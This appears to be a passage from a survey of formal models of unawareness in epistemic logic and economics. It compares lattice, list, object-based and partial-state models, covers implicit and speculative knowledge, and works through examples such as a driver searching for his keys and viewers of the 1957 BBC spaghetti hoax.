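An agent's suspicion that it is unaware of something can affect its behaviour. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, differences in information alone do not lead people to trade. Schipper reports that Board and Chung proved a no-trade theorem for agents who may differ in awareness but always consider it possible that they are unaware of something. Such agents have a reason to wonder why the other side is willing to trade, since it may have noticed something they overlooked. In *Object-Based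 Unawareness* (2022), Board and Chung also use their model to justify a legal doctrine under which courts interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it.

### How far the models are equivalent

In *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, Halpern and Rêgo showed that lists of formulas and the lattice are interchangeable for many purposes. They start from a list model with propositionally determined awareness and a partition for each agent, and copy every state once for each vocabulary. The copies form a lattice. A formula about explicit knowledge is true at an original state exactly when it is true at each copy whose vocabulary contains all the formula's letters. Walt's four states and two letters give sixteen states instead of the nine used earlier, because (p, q) and (p, ¬q) have separate copies in the vocabulary of p.

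The construction in the other direction turns the states of any lattice into the states of a list model. Every formula then has a truth value at every state, so q becomes true or false even at the state (p). But the theorem compares the two models only for formulas that already had a truth value in the lattice.

Knowledge in the lattice therefore corresponds to K, not to L. The theorem also covers awareness, because Modica and Rustichini's definition of awareness holds for K under these conditions. It does not cover implicit knowledge, because the original lattice has no counterpart to it.

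In *Awareness Logic*, Belardinelli and Rendsvig developed a model between the two, called a Kripke lattice. They start with a Kripke model, which has states, truth values and an accessibility relation for each agent. For every set of atomic formulas, they add a copy of the whole model that keeps only those formulas. Each copy preserves the accessibility relations, and no two states merge.

Each agent also has an awareness map, which takes a state to a copy of the same state in the vocabulary she is aware of. The map must meet three conditions:

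- **Downwards.** The copy has the same vocabulary as the state the map started from, or a smaller one.
- **Introspective idempotence.** The agent has the same vocabulary at every state accessible from the copy.
- **No surprises.** If we delete a letter from the description of a state, the agent's vocabulary there loses that letter, if she had it, and otherwise stays the same.

We find what an agent considers possible, in the sense of the original lattice, by applying her awareness map and then collecting the states accessible from the result. If we skip the map, we get her implicit knowledge at the full state.

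Walt's nine-state lattice does not specify whether he has seen the keys on the dashboard without noticing them, but a Kripke lattice must. In Belardinelli and Rendsvig's conversion, a full state is accessible if its projection lies in Walt's possibility set, {(p)}. Both (p, q) and (p, ¬q) are then accessible, so Walt has no implicit knowledge of where the keys are. A Kripke lattice in which only (p, q) was accessible would fit the nine-state lattice equally well.

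Belardinelli and Rendsvig proved that Kripke lattices are equivalent to list models for both implicit and explicit knowledge, but left open the corresponding question about the original lattice. Belardinelli and Schipper answered it by adding implicit knowledge to the original lattice. In one version they derived implicit knowledge from explicit knowledge, and in another they took implicit knowledge and awareness as basic. They then proved that the extended lattice is equivalent to list models for both kinds of knowledge.

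*Two models of unawareness* (Board, Chung and Schipper, 2009) compares the object-based model with the lattice by embedding one in the other. An embedding matches each event of the first model with its own event in the second and preserves the operators. Schipper states the theorem for agents whose knowledge is always true and satisfies the introspection principles. Every object-based model of this kind embeds in a lattice. Every lattice also embeds in an object-based model, but possibly one in which agents do not know what they are aware of. The two directions match exactly if we drop generalised reflexivity and stationarity from the lattice, and drop the corresponding conditions from the object-based model along with the requirement that agents know what they are aware of. Schipper notes that a different embedding might give an exact match without these changes, but the question was still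 open in 2014.

The table lists what each result covers. "List models" are those with propositionally determined awareness.

| Result | Models | Operators preserved | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Rêgo | List models and the lattice | Explicit knowledge, awareness | Implicit knowledge, quantifiers |
| Belardinelli and Rendsvig | Kripke lattices with partitions and the lattice | Explicit knowledge, awareness | Implicit knowledge, quantifiers |
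| Belardinelli and Rendsvig | Kripke lattices and list models | Explicit and implicit knowledge, awareness | Quantifiers |
| Belardinelli and Schipper | The lattice with implicit knowledge and list models | Explicit and implicit knowledge, awareness | Quantifiers |
| Board and colleagues | Object-based models and the lattice | Explicit knowledge, awareness | Implicit knowledge, quantifiers |

None of these theorems covers quantifiers, so they do not show that the lattice can represent the doctor's suspicion. Halpern and Rêgo found that, without quantifiers, their 2009 logic has exactly the same axioms as the lattice, but they wrote that it was unclear how to express knowledge of one's own unawareness directly in the lattice.

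### The complaint about syntax

Economists often object that a list of formulas mixes syntax into semantics. A semantics should explain what formulas mean by relating them to something else, such as sets of states, but in the logic of general awareness, "Walt is aware of q" is true simply because the modeller has put q on Walt's list. They also have a practical objection, since models in economics usually specify states and actions but no formal language. Schipper observed in 2014 that every application of unawareness up to then had avoided specifying one.

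An economist and a computer scientist argue about this in Belardinelli and Schipper's fictional conversation. The computer scientist calls it a minor aesthetic issue and says the list's flexibility more than makes up for it. He adds that the lattice's many state spaces must make it harder to apply too.

If awareness is propositionally determined, the objection has little force, because Halpern and Rêgo showed in 2009 how to do without the list. Each state has its own language, and an agent counts as aware of φ if "φ or not φ" is true at every state she considers possible. For that, the language of each of those states must contain all the letters in φ. Every formula on her list passes this test, because her list must fit within the language of every state she considers possible. To ensure that no other formula passes, which would make the list redundant, Halpern and Rêgo require any letter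 she is unaware of to be missing from the language of at least one state she considers possible. This is reasonable if these letters are only labels, since she has no reason to use the same label for an unknown thing in every state.

The model still includes language, because every state now comes with a vocabulary. But the alternatives also need more than sets of states. The lattice assigns a space to each event, including empty events, and Board and Chung attach a set of objects to each event. For that reason, Schipper does not count the object-based model as purely event-based.

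The list cannot be replaced in this way when modeling order effects or limits on computation. "p and q" and "q and p" are the same event in a standard state space, in the lattice and in the object-based model, so only a list of formulas can represent an agent who is aware of one and not the other. Schipper grants that a list may be better for such applications, though he notes that nobody had yet explored them.

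The economist in the conversation also complains that agents could not use a list model themselves. If we showed Walt his own model, he would see the letter q and think of the car. The computer scientist suggests giving each agent a version without the letters that the agent is unaware of. Belardinelli and Schipper construct such a family, with one model for each vocabulary, and the models agree on every formula they can all express. Walt could then reason with the model for p, in which the car does not appear.

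## Partial states and whether knowledge defines awareness

Holliday's model has one space of states and one kind of event, and adds only an order on the states. Unlike the lattice and the object-based model, it attaches nothing extra to events. The model follows the economist Robert Aumann in representing knowledge with a correspondence, a rule that assigns a set of states to each state, and it uses a correspondence for awareness as well. Holliday circulated it as a working paper in August 2024, and the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* published it in 2025.

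### States that leave questions open

A partial state may leave some questions unsettled. One state refines another if it settles every question the other settles in the same way, and perhaps settles further questions. Every state therefore refines itself.

Let p again stand for "it is raining" and q for "the keys are in the car". Our example has nine partial states, written like the states of the lattice but now all in a single space. The state (⊤) settles nothing. The states (p), (¬p), (q) and (¬q) each settle one question, and the other four, such as (p, ¬q), settle both. So (p, q) refines (p) and (q), and all nine states refine (⊤).

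The negation of an event looks ahead to refinements:

¬E = {ω : no refinement of ω is in E}

The state (p) is not in the negation of "the keys are in the car", because (p, q) refines (p). It is not in the event either, so (p) leaves open whether the keys are in the car. Holliday's method is related to forcing, a technique set theorists use to build models from partial descriptions.

A set of states E is an event if it meets two conditions:

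- If a state is in E, so are all its refinements.
- If a state is not in E, at least one of its refinements is in ¬E.

By the second condition, a state is outside an event only if some way of filling in the state's details makes the event false. The event "E and F" is the intersection of E and F. A state belongs to "E or F" if each of its refinements can be refined further into a state in E or a state in F.

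These definitions give different results from the lattice, even though the nine labels are the same:

| Formula | States in the lattice | States in the single space |
|---|---|---|
| p | (p), (p, q), (p, ¬q) | the same three |
| p or q | (p, q), (p, ¬q), (¬p, q) | those three, (p) and (q) |
| q or not q | the six that mention q | all nine |
| q and not q | none, labelled with S_q | none |

In the lattice there is no fact about the keys at (p), whereas in the single space there is one that (p) leaves out. Adding either q or not q to (p) makes "q or not q" true, so all tautologies express the same event, the whole space Ω, and all contradictions express the empty set, which needs no labels. "It is raining" entails "it is raining or the keys are in the car", as in ordinary logic.

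The lattice had 26 events, but this space has 16, the same number as a standard space with four complete states. In this example, each event is determined by which of the four complete states it contains. The five incomplete states add no events, but an awareness correspondence can pick them out. In a standard space, it could pick out only complete states, and someone who has never thought of the car has none of those in mind.

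### Awareness, knowledge and belief

Like Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, Holliday allows an agent to be aware of a coarse description of the world and unaware of a finer one. At each state, the awareness correspondence specifies the partial states the agent has in mind. For the example, we can use a simple test of whether Walt is aware of an event E. He is aware of E if every state in E refines some state in E that he has in mind, and every state in ¬E refines some state in ¬E that he has in mind.

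Suppose he has only (⊤), (p) and (¬p) in mind. He is aware of "it is raining", because every state in that event refines (p) and every state in its negation refines (¬p). He is not aware of "the keys are in the car", because that event contains (q), which refines only itself and (⊤). He does not have (q) in mind, and (⊤) is outside the event. Of the sixteen events, he is aware only of "it is raining", its negation, Ω and the empty set, which are the four that formulas containing only p can express.

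A knowledge correspondence gives the states compatible with an agent's information. We say the agent knows an event E if he is aware of E and E holds in all of these states. Belief can be defined the same way, except that the set of states may not include the true one.

Suppose that Walt's car chimes when someone leaves the keys in it. If it chimes, he thinks of the car and knows that the keys are there. If it is silent, he does not think of the car and infers nothing from the silence. He can see the weather either way.

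| At | He has in mind | Compatible with his information |
|---|---|---|
| (p, q) | all nine states | (p, q) |
| (¬p, q) | all nine states | (¬p, q) |
| (q) | all nine states | (q) and its refinements |
| (p) and (p, ¬q) | (⊤), (p), (¬p) | (p) and its refinements |
| (¬p) and (¬p, ¬q) | (⊤), (p), (¬p) | (¬p) and its refinements |
| (⊤) and (¬q) | (⊤), (p), (¬p) | all nine states |

Let [q] be the event that the keys are in the car. Walt is aware of [q] exactly where it is true, so A([q]) = [q] and U([q]) = [¬q]. State (p) leaves open whether the car chimes, and therefore whether Walt is aware of [q]. At (p, ¬q), he knows that it is raining but does not know that it is raining or the keys are in the car, although the first event is a subset of the second. The lattice avoided this failure of monotonicity by changing which events entail which. Here entailment is classical, and an agent's knowledge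 extends only to the consequences he is aware of.

### The overconfident investor

The chiming car is a version of Watson's silent night, an example Holliday also uses. The Watson example was a problem for Modica and Rustichini's definition of awareness of E as knowing E or knowing that one does not know E, A(E) = K(E) ∪ K(¬K(E)). The lattice also uses this definition, and Holliday rejects it. The counterexample is an overconfident investor. Let E be the event that a share price will rise, and suppose that it will fall.

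1. The investor is aware of E, because she is thinking about it.
2. She does not know E, because E is false and people can know only truths.
3. She is convinced that she does know E.
4. Nobody knows a thing while being convinced of the opposite, so she does not know that she does not know E.
5. By 2 and 4, she satisfies neither half of the definition, which therefore makes her unaware of E. That contradicts 1.

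The first premise is hard to deny if she has just put her savings into the shares. The definition assumes that anyone who has a question in mind but does not know the answer can tell that she does not know it, and the investor cannot.

No formula based on knowledge alone can repair the definition. When the price will rise, the investor knows it; when it will fall, her information is compatible with both outcomes. If we ignore the weather, Walt's knowledge operator has exactly the same structure. When the keys are in the car, he knows it, and when they are not, his information is compatible with both possibilities. But the investor is aware of the question when the price will fall, while Walt is unaware of his when the keys are not in the car. Any rule that derived awareness from the knowledge operator alone would treat them alike, so it would be wrong about one of them.

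Their beliefs differ, since she is sure of something and he has no view, but adding belief to the rule would not be enough. A more cautious investor might have the same information, suspend judgement about the price, and be unable to tell whether her hunch amounts to knowledge. She would know and believe no more about the price than Walt does about the car, but she would be thinking about her question, while he is not thinking about his.

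### A defence of the definition

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper have a good reply, which is that their model does not depend on the formula. In *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz and colleagues also consider a definition that refers to the space containing the agent's possibility set:

Ã(E) = {ω : Π(ω) ⊆ S(E)↑}

Under the definition based on spaces, an agent is aware of E if every state she considers possible has the vocabulary to express E. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper show that this definition always agrees with the one based on knowledge in the lattice. *Preference-Based Unawareness* starts from the definition based on spaces and mentions the knowledge formula as an equivalent alternative. Belardinelli and Schipper list the formula among the properties of awareness that Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proved.

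The two definitions agree because of the conditions on possibility sets. Stationarity guarantees that an agent who is aware of E but does not know it knows that she does not know it. The investor violates this condition, so the lattice as Heifetz, Meier and Schipper defined it cannot represent her. They imposed stationarity to study unawareness in people who make no other mistakes. The formula is a theorem about such people, so the investor is not a counterexample to it.

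The definition based on spaces also works when the conditions are relaxed. Heifetz and colleagues note that Halpern and Rêgo studied versions of the lattice in which agents may be deluded or may lack introspection even about things of which they are aware. If we put the investor in a lattice without stationarity, her possibility set when the price will fall contains a state where it rises and a state where it falls. Both states can express E, so this definition correctly counts her as aware of E, while under the formula based on knowledge she is still unaware of it.

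In one sense this still defines awareness by knowledge, namely knowledge of the tautology "E or not E". Halpern and Rêgo use the same idea for formulas in their logic, where each state has its own language, and show that under minimal assumptions it agrees with Modica and Rustichini's definition. But the idea works only if different questions have different tautologies. In Holliday's model "E or not E" is always Ω, so we can't tell from an agent's knowledge of Ω which questions the agent has in mind.

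So the formula fails as a general definition, and Holliday is right to treat awareness as a separate notion in a model with a single algebra of events. The lattice can recover awareness from knowledge even for the investor, but it uses information about vocabulary already built into its events.

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, is more optimistic about what knowledge alone can do. Rathke assumes only that knowledge is true and monotonic, and gives up necessitation, so K(Ω) may be smaller than Ω. The agent then never knows that she is outside K(Ω). Any state in which she knew this would have to be outside K(Ω), because knowledge is true, but also inside it, because knowledge is monotonic. She therefore cannot know whether she knows everything. If she later learns something new, she can know that she used to be missing something, but not whether anything is still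 missing.

Rathke observes that K(Ω) takes a position similar to that of an awareness set in other models, and suggests that knowledge might represent awareness without a separate operator. But K(Ω) is the same set whatever event we ask about, so it cannot represent that an agent is aware of one event and not another. If Walt knows that it is raining, then by monotonicity his state is in K(Ω), even when he has not thought of the car.

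### Weakening plausibility

Separating awareness from knowledge does not by itself avoid the 1998 impossibility theorem, which left U undefined. Holliday's events obey classical logic, so the theorem applies to them, and one of its axioms has to change. Holliday changes plausibility, which said that an agent who is unaware of E does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. The replacement, called Nontrivial Plausibility, makes an exception for trivial events:

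if ¬K(E) ≠ Ω, then U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).

The original axiom sounds right because "I do not know that the keys are in the car" seems to be a thought about the car. If there are states in which Walt would know E, the event ¬K(E) excludes those states, and we would expect him to need E in mind to know ¬K(E). But if there is no state in which he knows E, then ¬K(E) is Ω. He can know Ω by knowing that it is either raining or not, without thinking of the car.

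The chiming car shows that Plausibility needs only a slight weakening. Walt knows [q] wherever it is true, so ¬K([q]) is [¬q], which is not trivial. He never knows [¬q], because he is unaware of it where it is true, so Plausibility holds for [q] in its original form. For [¬q], K([¬q]) is empty, so ¬K([¬q]) is Ω, which Walt always knows. Yet he is unaware of [¬q] when the car is silent, which the original axiom forbids and the weaker one allows.

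The proof of the theorem needs plausibility for exactly this kind of event. It applies the axiom to U(E), here [¬q], and KU introspection has already guaranteed that nobody ever knows U(E). The condition in Nontrivial Plausibility is therefore never met at that step, and the proof cannot continue. The remaining axioms all hold in the example:

- **AU introspection.** U([q]) and U(U([q])) are both [¬q].
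- **KU introspection.** K(U([q])) is K([¬q]), which is empty.
- **Necessitation.** Walt is always aware of Ω, so K(Ω) = Ω.

The same is true of the other events Walt is sometimes unaware of. He also knows about the weather throughout, which was impossible in the model with one state of total ignorance.

The exception will seem odd to anyone who thinks of knowledge as an attitude to sentences. When the car is silent, the model implies that Walt knows the event expressed by "Walt does not know that the keys are somewhere other than the car", although he has not thought of the car. One can reply that he knows this event under another description. That reply is convincing if we only want to model events, but it does not explain how Walt could have this attitude to the sentence.

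### The representation theorem

A Boolean algebra is any collection of elements with operations "and", "or" and "not" that obey the laws of classical logic. The elements need not be sets of states. Holliday proves that any Boolean algebra with awareness, knowledge or belief operators of the kinds the model allows arises from some space of partial states with a correspondence for each operator.

Given an awareness operator on a finite algebra, every element except the contradiction becomes a partial state, and one state refines another if it entails it. At state x, the agent has y in mind if x entails that she is aware of y. The largest state in the event for y is y itself, which refines no other state in that event. By the earlier test, she can therefore be aware of the event only if she has y in mind. She must also have "not y" in mind, which follows if awareness is symmetric. The correspondence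 thus recovers the original awareness operator.

For the sixteen events about rain and keys, this construction yields fifteen partial states, six more than before. One of the new states settles only that p and q are not both true. With it we can describe an agent who has in mind "it is raining and the keys are in the car" and its negation, but neither the rain nor the keys separately. Holliday has to allow such agents because Fritz and Lederman's theorem about awareness of conjunctions applies to any Boolean algebra.

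Modelling unawareness of events therefore requires only one ordered space, much less than the earlier constructions suggest. It needs no formal language and no separate space for each vocabulary. It does not need complete states either, because the theorem also covers algebras in which every description can be refined further. The theorem does not cover the lattice's own events, which include many different tautologies and so do not form a Boolean algebra. It also does not help a modeller who wants Walt to be aware of one tautology and unaware of another, since Holliday treats all tautologies as the same event.

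## Adding implicit beliefs about what is not considered

In the lattice and in Holliday's model, Walt's unawareness of the car means that none of the states he has in mind settles whether the keys are there. This explains why he would leave out the car if someone asked him to list everything he believed, but not why he goes through his pocket a third time. If he were neutral about whether the keys were in the car, he would have no reason to be so sure that they were in one of three other places. To predict what he does, a model has to both make him unaware of the car and give him a belief about it.

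Some riddles depend on beliefs of this sort. De Jager's example is "What is brown and sticky?" The answer is a stick. People miss it because they take "sticky" to mean "adhesive", but only because the other reading has not occurred to them. Stalnaker had also discussed riddles, but he used "presupposition" both for beliefs like this and for beliefs that rest on evidence. De Jager calls the first kind "assumptions" to distinguish them from the second.

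De Jager argues that assumptions select the possibilities worth planning for, which is more useful than just keeping their number manageable by merging states. Someone reaching for a banana does not consider that it might fly away when she gets close. That is very unlikely, and she would have no sensible plan for it. If she only failed to distinguish bananas that fly away from bananas that stay put, her merged possibility would include both, and she could not conclude that reaching for the banana would work.

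### Rejected states and unconsidered states

In Fagin and Halpern's logic of general awareness, an agent implicitly believes whatever is true at all the accessible states, even if the agent has not considered it. De Jager tests the logic on Vera, the viewer who believed the BBC's 1957 report of a Swiss spaghetti harvest. Vera considers whether spaghetti grows on trees (s), but not whether the report is a joke (j). The true state is (¬s, j).

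| State | Vera's attitude while watching | After someone mentions that it is 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| (s, ¬j) | believes it | possible |
| (¬s, ¬j) | has considered and rejected it | still rejected |
| (¬s, j) | has never considered it | possible |
| (s, j) | has never considered it | possible |

In the list model, only (s, ¬j) is accessible to Vera, and her list contains the formulas built from s. The model therefore correctly implies that she believes explicitly that spaghetti grows on trees and implicitly that the report is not a joke. But the other three states are all inaccessible, and nothing marks (¬s, ¬j) as the one she has rejected. The model therefore does not explain why the reminder should make (¬s, j) accessible but not (¬s, ¬j), which her evidence still excludes.

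De Jager's remedy is to add a second accessibility relation for the states an agent has in mind. For Vera, a rule based on her list could replace this relation. The rule is that she has considered a state if it agrees with some accessible state on every letter missing from her list. It works in her case because (¬s, ¬j) agrees with (s, ¬j) about the joke and the other two states do not.

But suppose her neighbour Victor is watching too. A BBC producer once assured him, wrongly, that the programme never broadcasts jokes, though he isn't thinking about that now. He has the same accessible state and list as Vera. When someone mentions the date, he remembers what the producer told him and goes on believing in the trees. No rule that uses only the accessible states and the list could predict both reactions. The filter can predict them because it also records evidence about things the agent is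 not thinking about. Unlike Vera's information set, Victor's excludes the two states in which the report is a joke.

### Why the lattice has no contingent assumptions

The list logic can at least represent Vera's belief that the report is serious. De Jager argues that the 2008 version of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's lattice, which is built from sentences, cannot represent even that. Let p again stand for "it is raining" and q for "the keys are in the car", and suppose Walt has only the weather in mind.

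1. All his possibilities lie in the space S_p, whose only states are (p) and (¬p).
2. Two full states project to each of these. Both (p, q) and (p, ¬q) project to (p), and both (¬p, q) and (¬p, ¬q) project to (¬p).
3. The full states compatible with Walt's view are the ones that project into his possibility set. If one member of a pair is among them, so is the other.
4. If Walt assumed that the keys were not in the car, these full states would include at least one where q is false and none where q is true. By step 3, that is impossible.

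The lattice also requires Walt's possibilities to include the projection of the true state. Without that requirement, he could be wrong about the rain, but he still could not assume anything about the car, because his view would include both members of a pair or neither.

The argument applies to more than the formula "not q". Some formula about the rain is true in exactly the full states that project into Walt's possibility set. Walt explicitly believes this formula, so anything that holds in all those states follows logically from it. If he believes that it is raining, one could say that he implicitly believes that it is raining or the keys are in the car. One could also say, as de Jager suggests, that he implicitly believes that the keys are in the car or they are not, since none of his possibilities contradicts this. But he cannot have an implicit belief that is true at (p, ¬q) and false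 at (p, q).

De Jager qualifies the claim in a footnote, crediting Oliver Board with clearing up the point. The argument requires (p) to be a single state. This holds in the lattice built from sentences, where two states that contain the same formulas are the same state. But Board and colleagues compared the object-based model with lattices in which every lower space has as many states as the top one. In such a lattice, S_p has two rainy states, (p)₁ below (p, q) and (p)₂ below (p, ¬q). If Walt's possibility set is {(p)₂}, the only full state that projects into it is (p, ¬q), so the model does encode a belief that the keys are not in the car.

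A drawback of duplicating the states is that events can differ in ways Walt's language cannot express, since no formula in his vocabulary distinguishes (p)₁ from (p)₂. The set {(p)₂, (p, ¬q)} is an event with base space S_p, and it contains Walt's only possibility, (p)₂. By the lattice's definitions, he is therefore aware of this event and explicitly knows it, which is odd because its only full state is one where the keys are not in the car. If the keys are in the car, generalised reflexivity rules out Walt's possibility set because it does not contain (p)₁. Modelling a false assumption therefore requires giving up that condition as well as duplicating the states.

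### Implicit knowledge in the lattice

Belardinelli and Schipper add implicit knowledge to the lattice without needing duplicate states. They keep the possibility set Π(ω), which now represents only explicit knowledge, and add an implicit possibility set Λ(ω) that satisfies five conditions:

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | The actual state is always implicitly possible | ω ∈ Λ(ω) |
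| Stationarity | Her implicit possibility set is the same at every state in it | If ω′ ∈ Λ(ω), then Λ(ω′) = Λ(ω) |
| Projections preserve implicit knowledge | Removing vocabulary from the description of a state does not otherwise change what she implicitly knows there | The projection of Λ(ω) to S is Λ(ω_S) |
| Explicit measurability | She implicitly knows what she explicitly knows | If ω′ ∈ Λ(ω), then Π(ω′) = Π(ω) |
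| Implicit measurability | Within her vocabulary, she explicitly knows what she implicitly knows | If ω′ ∈ Π(ω), then Λ(ω′) is the projection of Λ(ω) to the space of Π(ω) |

Every state in Λ(ω) lies in the same space as ω. At (p, q), for example, Walt's implicit possibilities are full states, although he could not describe them fully. Belardinelli and Schipper prove that projecting Λ(ω) to the space of Π(ω) always gives Π(ω), a property they call "coherence".

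The agent implicitly knows E, written L(E), at the states where Λ(ω) ⊆ E. It follows from coherence that explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness, as in the list logic:

K(E) = L(E) ∩ A(E)

Suppose Walt explicitly knows E, so that Π(ω) lies inside E. Every state in Λ(ω) projects into Π(ω), and an event contains every state that projects into it, so Λ(ω) also lies inside E, which means he implicitly knows E. He is also aware of E, because agents in the lattice are aware of every event they explicitly know. Conversely, suppose he implicitly knows E and is aware of it. His vocabulary can then express E, so the projection of Λ(ω) to the space of Π(ω) stays inside E. That projection is Π(ω), so he explicitly knows E.

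Implicit knowledge has all the properties of knowledge in a partition model, including full negative introspection.

However, the five conditions do not determine everything that Walt implicitly knows. When he sees the weather and has not thought of the car, his implicit possibility set at (p, q) could be either of the two sets that Li's model allowed, {(p, q), (p, ¬q)} or {(p, q)}. The conditions rule out some combinations. For example, he cannot implicitly know where the keys are on dry days but not on rainy days. If he did, projecting his implicit possibility set at the rainy state (p, q) to S_q would give {(q), (¬q)}, and projecting his set at the dry state (¬p, q) would give {(q)}, but the state (q) can have only one implicit possibility set.

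In 2023, Belardinelli and Schipper described implicit knowledge as derived from explicit knowledge. In the 2024 version of the paper, they describe it as defined to be consistent with explicit knowledge. This is more accurate because the same explicit knowledge can be consistent with different implicit knowledge.

Their second version of the model starts from Λ and an awareness function that assigns each state the space the agent can describe. The agent's space is never more expressive than the one containing the state, and it is the same at every state the agent implicitly considers possible. Further conditions keep the awareness function consistent across projections. Π(ω) is then the projection of Λ(ω) to the agent's space, so Λ and the awareness function determine Π uniquely. Π satisfies all the conditions that Heifetz, Meier and Schipper imposed in 2006. If Walt's implicit possibility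 set is {(p, q)} and his space is S_p, his explicit possibility set is {(p)}. If he were also aware of the car, his explicit set would be {(p, q)}, and he would know that the keys were there.

Belardinelli and Schipper also prove that Halpern's axioms for propositionally determined awareness, extended to several agents, are complete for both versions. A formula is provable from these axioms exactly when it is true at every state that gives it a truth value, in every lattice of this kind. Earlier axioms for the lattice had covered only explicit knowledge and awareness. The proof relies on the fact that the same axioms are complete for list models and that the two kinds of model are equivalent. To turn a lattice into a list model, one keeps only the top space, takes the accessible states from Λ, and puts on the agent's list every formula that the space of Π(ω) can express.

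### False assumptions

Implicit knowledge in this sense is always true, because reflexivity puts the actual state in Λ(ω). Vera's assumption that the report is not a joke is false, so she cannot implicitly know it. The nine-state lattice can represent an assumption like hers if we drop reflexivity and require separately that Λ(ω) stay in the same space as ω. Suppose Walt wrongly assumes that the keys are not in the car. His implicit possibility set can be {(p, ¬q)} at (p, q) and (p, ¬q), {(¬p, ¬q)} at the other two full states, and {(¬q)} at (q) and (¬q). At each of the remaining three states, the set contains only that state. The other four conditions and coherence still hold, and Walt's explicit knowledge of the weather does not change.

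In their fictional conversation between researchers, Belardinelli and Schipper consider whether implicit knowledge should be so reliable. The psychologist mentions that many people reject the results of implicit bias tests as a description of what they think. The computer scientist suggests that implicit knowledge may contain more mistakes than explicit knowledge, because nobody has examined it or discussed it with others. The neuroscientist disagrees, arguing that people can walk over difficult ground without thinking about it and that the brain saves conscious reasoning for unusual problems. Belardinelli and Schipper leave weaker forms of implicit knowledge for future work.

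Allowing implicit knowledge to be false would solve only part of the problem. The computer scientist explains implicit knowledge as what the agent would explicitly know if it were aware of the topic. This fits Walt if he has seen the keys on the dashboard, and Victor, who still believes the report is serious when someone mentions the date. But Vera stops believing it as soon as she considers the question. The economist asks why knowledge should stay the same when awareness changes, and assumptions usually do change. A false implicit belief could be like Victor's or like Vera's, and we can't tell which from Λ alone.

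### Speculative knowledge

In some models, the truth values of formulas an agent has never considered do not represent the agent's attitudes. Van Ditmarsch, French and Velázquez-Quesada (2012), in *Action models for knowledge and awareness*, use the example of Alfred, who follows only football. He knows that England played the Netherlands yesterday but not who won, and he is unaware that England's rugby team also played. Their model has two accessible states. England wins the football in only one of them but wins the rugby in both, so by the usual definition Alfred implicitly knows that England won the rugby.

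To avoid this, they define speculative knowledge. An agent speculatively knows φ if φ is true at every accessible state however we interpret the letters the agent is unaware of. More exactly, φ must be true at every state, in any model, that matches an accessible state in everything the agent attends to. A state where England loses the rugby matches one of Alfred's accessible states in everything he attends to, so he does not speculatively know that England won. One of their axioms expresses the idea that an unconsidered topic cannot support conclusions about other things. Suppose Alfred speculatively knows "if England won the rugby, then φ", where φ does not mention the match. Then he speculatively knows φ itself.

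The same definitions apply to belief. While Vera is watching the broadcast, she has these beliefs:

| Formula | Implicit | Explicit | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | yes | yes | yes |
| s or j | yes | no | yes |
| j or not j | yes | no | yes |
| not j | yes | no | no |

An agent speculatively believes a formula without operators for knowledge or awareness exactly when the formula is true in every full state that projects into the agent's possibility set. Speculative belief therefore never includes a contingent assumption, for the same reason that the lattice has none. Any formula that Vera believes implicitly but not speculatively, such as "not j", concerns a topic she has not considered and does not follow from her explicit beliefs. But Victor's beliefs are the same in all three columns, so comparing the columns does not show whether a belief rests on an assumption or on evidence.

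Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define explicit knowledge as speculative knowledge plus awareness. For formulas like those in the table, this agrees with Fagin and Halpern's definition, but the two can give different results when an agent lacks introspection. Suppose that the agent can reach only t from s, and only u from t. The agent is aware of p at s but of nothing at t and u, and p is true at s and t. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, the agent explicitly knows at s that it implicitly knows p exactly when p is true at u. Yet nothing the agent attends to distinguishes the case where p is true at u from the case where it is false. With speculative knowledge, situations that an agent cannot tell apart always give it the same explicit knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues do not consider this a mistake by Fagin and Halpern, who exclude this example by assuming that an agent can reach directly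 any state it can reach in two steps.

One framework defines implicit knowledge of φ as what the agent would explicitly know after becoming aware of every propositional letter in φ, with nothing else changed. By this definition, Alfred, who is unaware of a rugby match, would learn who won just from a headline saying that the match had taken place. The framework therefore also allows a change in awareness to add states in which the match has different results. *Implicit, explicit and speculative knowledge* (2018) compares separate logics for these three kinds of knowledge, all interpreted on the same kind of model.

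### What determines an assumption

Whichever model one uses, something has to determine which propositions the agent assumes, since not just any proposition will do. De Jager remarks that if we explained Walt's search by saying he assumed the keys were in the dishwasher, people would doubt either the explanation or our use of the word "assumed".

One proposal is that people assume anything they have not noticed is absent. De Jager thinks the object-based model offers the best chance of deriving assumptions from unawareness, because it seems reasonable that an agent who is unaware of an object assumes it does not exist. The rule works for an interview that Walt has forgotten, if we count the interview as an object. It works less well for his car. Walt is hurrying because he has to drive across town, so he can hardly be assuming he has no car. De Jager also gives a more cautious version, in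 which Walt assumes that any object he is unaware of is irrelevant to finding the keys. That version covers the car and the sugar jar, but it requires the model to include the problem Walt is trying to solve. It also doesn't explain his other assumptions about the car, such as that it is still in the garage.

Another proposal is a closed-world default, which treats a statement as false unless it is listed as true. For example, if an airline's database lists no flight to Oslo on Tuesday, we conclude that there is none. De Jager comes close to this idea in a footnote about people who generalise from a single case and assume they have seen everything there is to see.

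The office key is a counterexample to both proposals. Let m stand for "my key opens my office" and c for "my key opens my colleague's office". A person arriving at work attends to neither, but assumes that m is true and c is false. A closed-world default would make both false, so the person would expect to be locked out. If the basic letters stood for the negations of m and c instead, the default would make those negations false, and the person would expect the key to open both doors. Using c and the negation of m as the basic letters would give the right result, but then we would be choosing the letters to fit the assumptions. Any rule that uses only the person's unawareness of m and c must treat them alike, which is why the filter needs the function v.

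The person's past experience distinguishes the two doors, because the key has opened one of them every morning. De Jager attributes many assumptions to this kind of induction, such as that the building is not on fire, or that one's employer has not gone out of business overnight. People also assume that distant places and times resemble their own. Travellers are surprised by what counts as polite abroad, and audiences do not notice that the actors in a period drama are too tall and too healthy. A belief that once rested on evidence can also become an assumption if nobody questions it for long enough.

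Past experience is evidence of a sort, which makes these cases harder to classify than Walt's. But even if the key has worked on a thousand mornings, someone could have changed the lock last night. The state in which the lock was changed therefore stays in the information set, but it is not in the belief set because the person has not thought of it. If someone mentions a locksmith, the person may well still expect the key to work. But as de Jager says of such cases, they would have to admit that precedent was their only reason.

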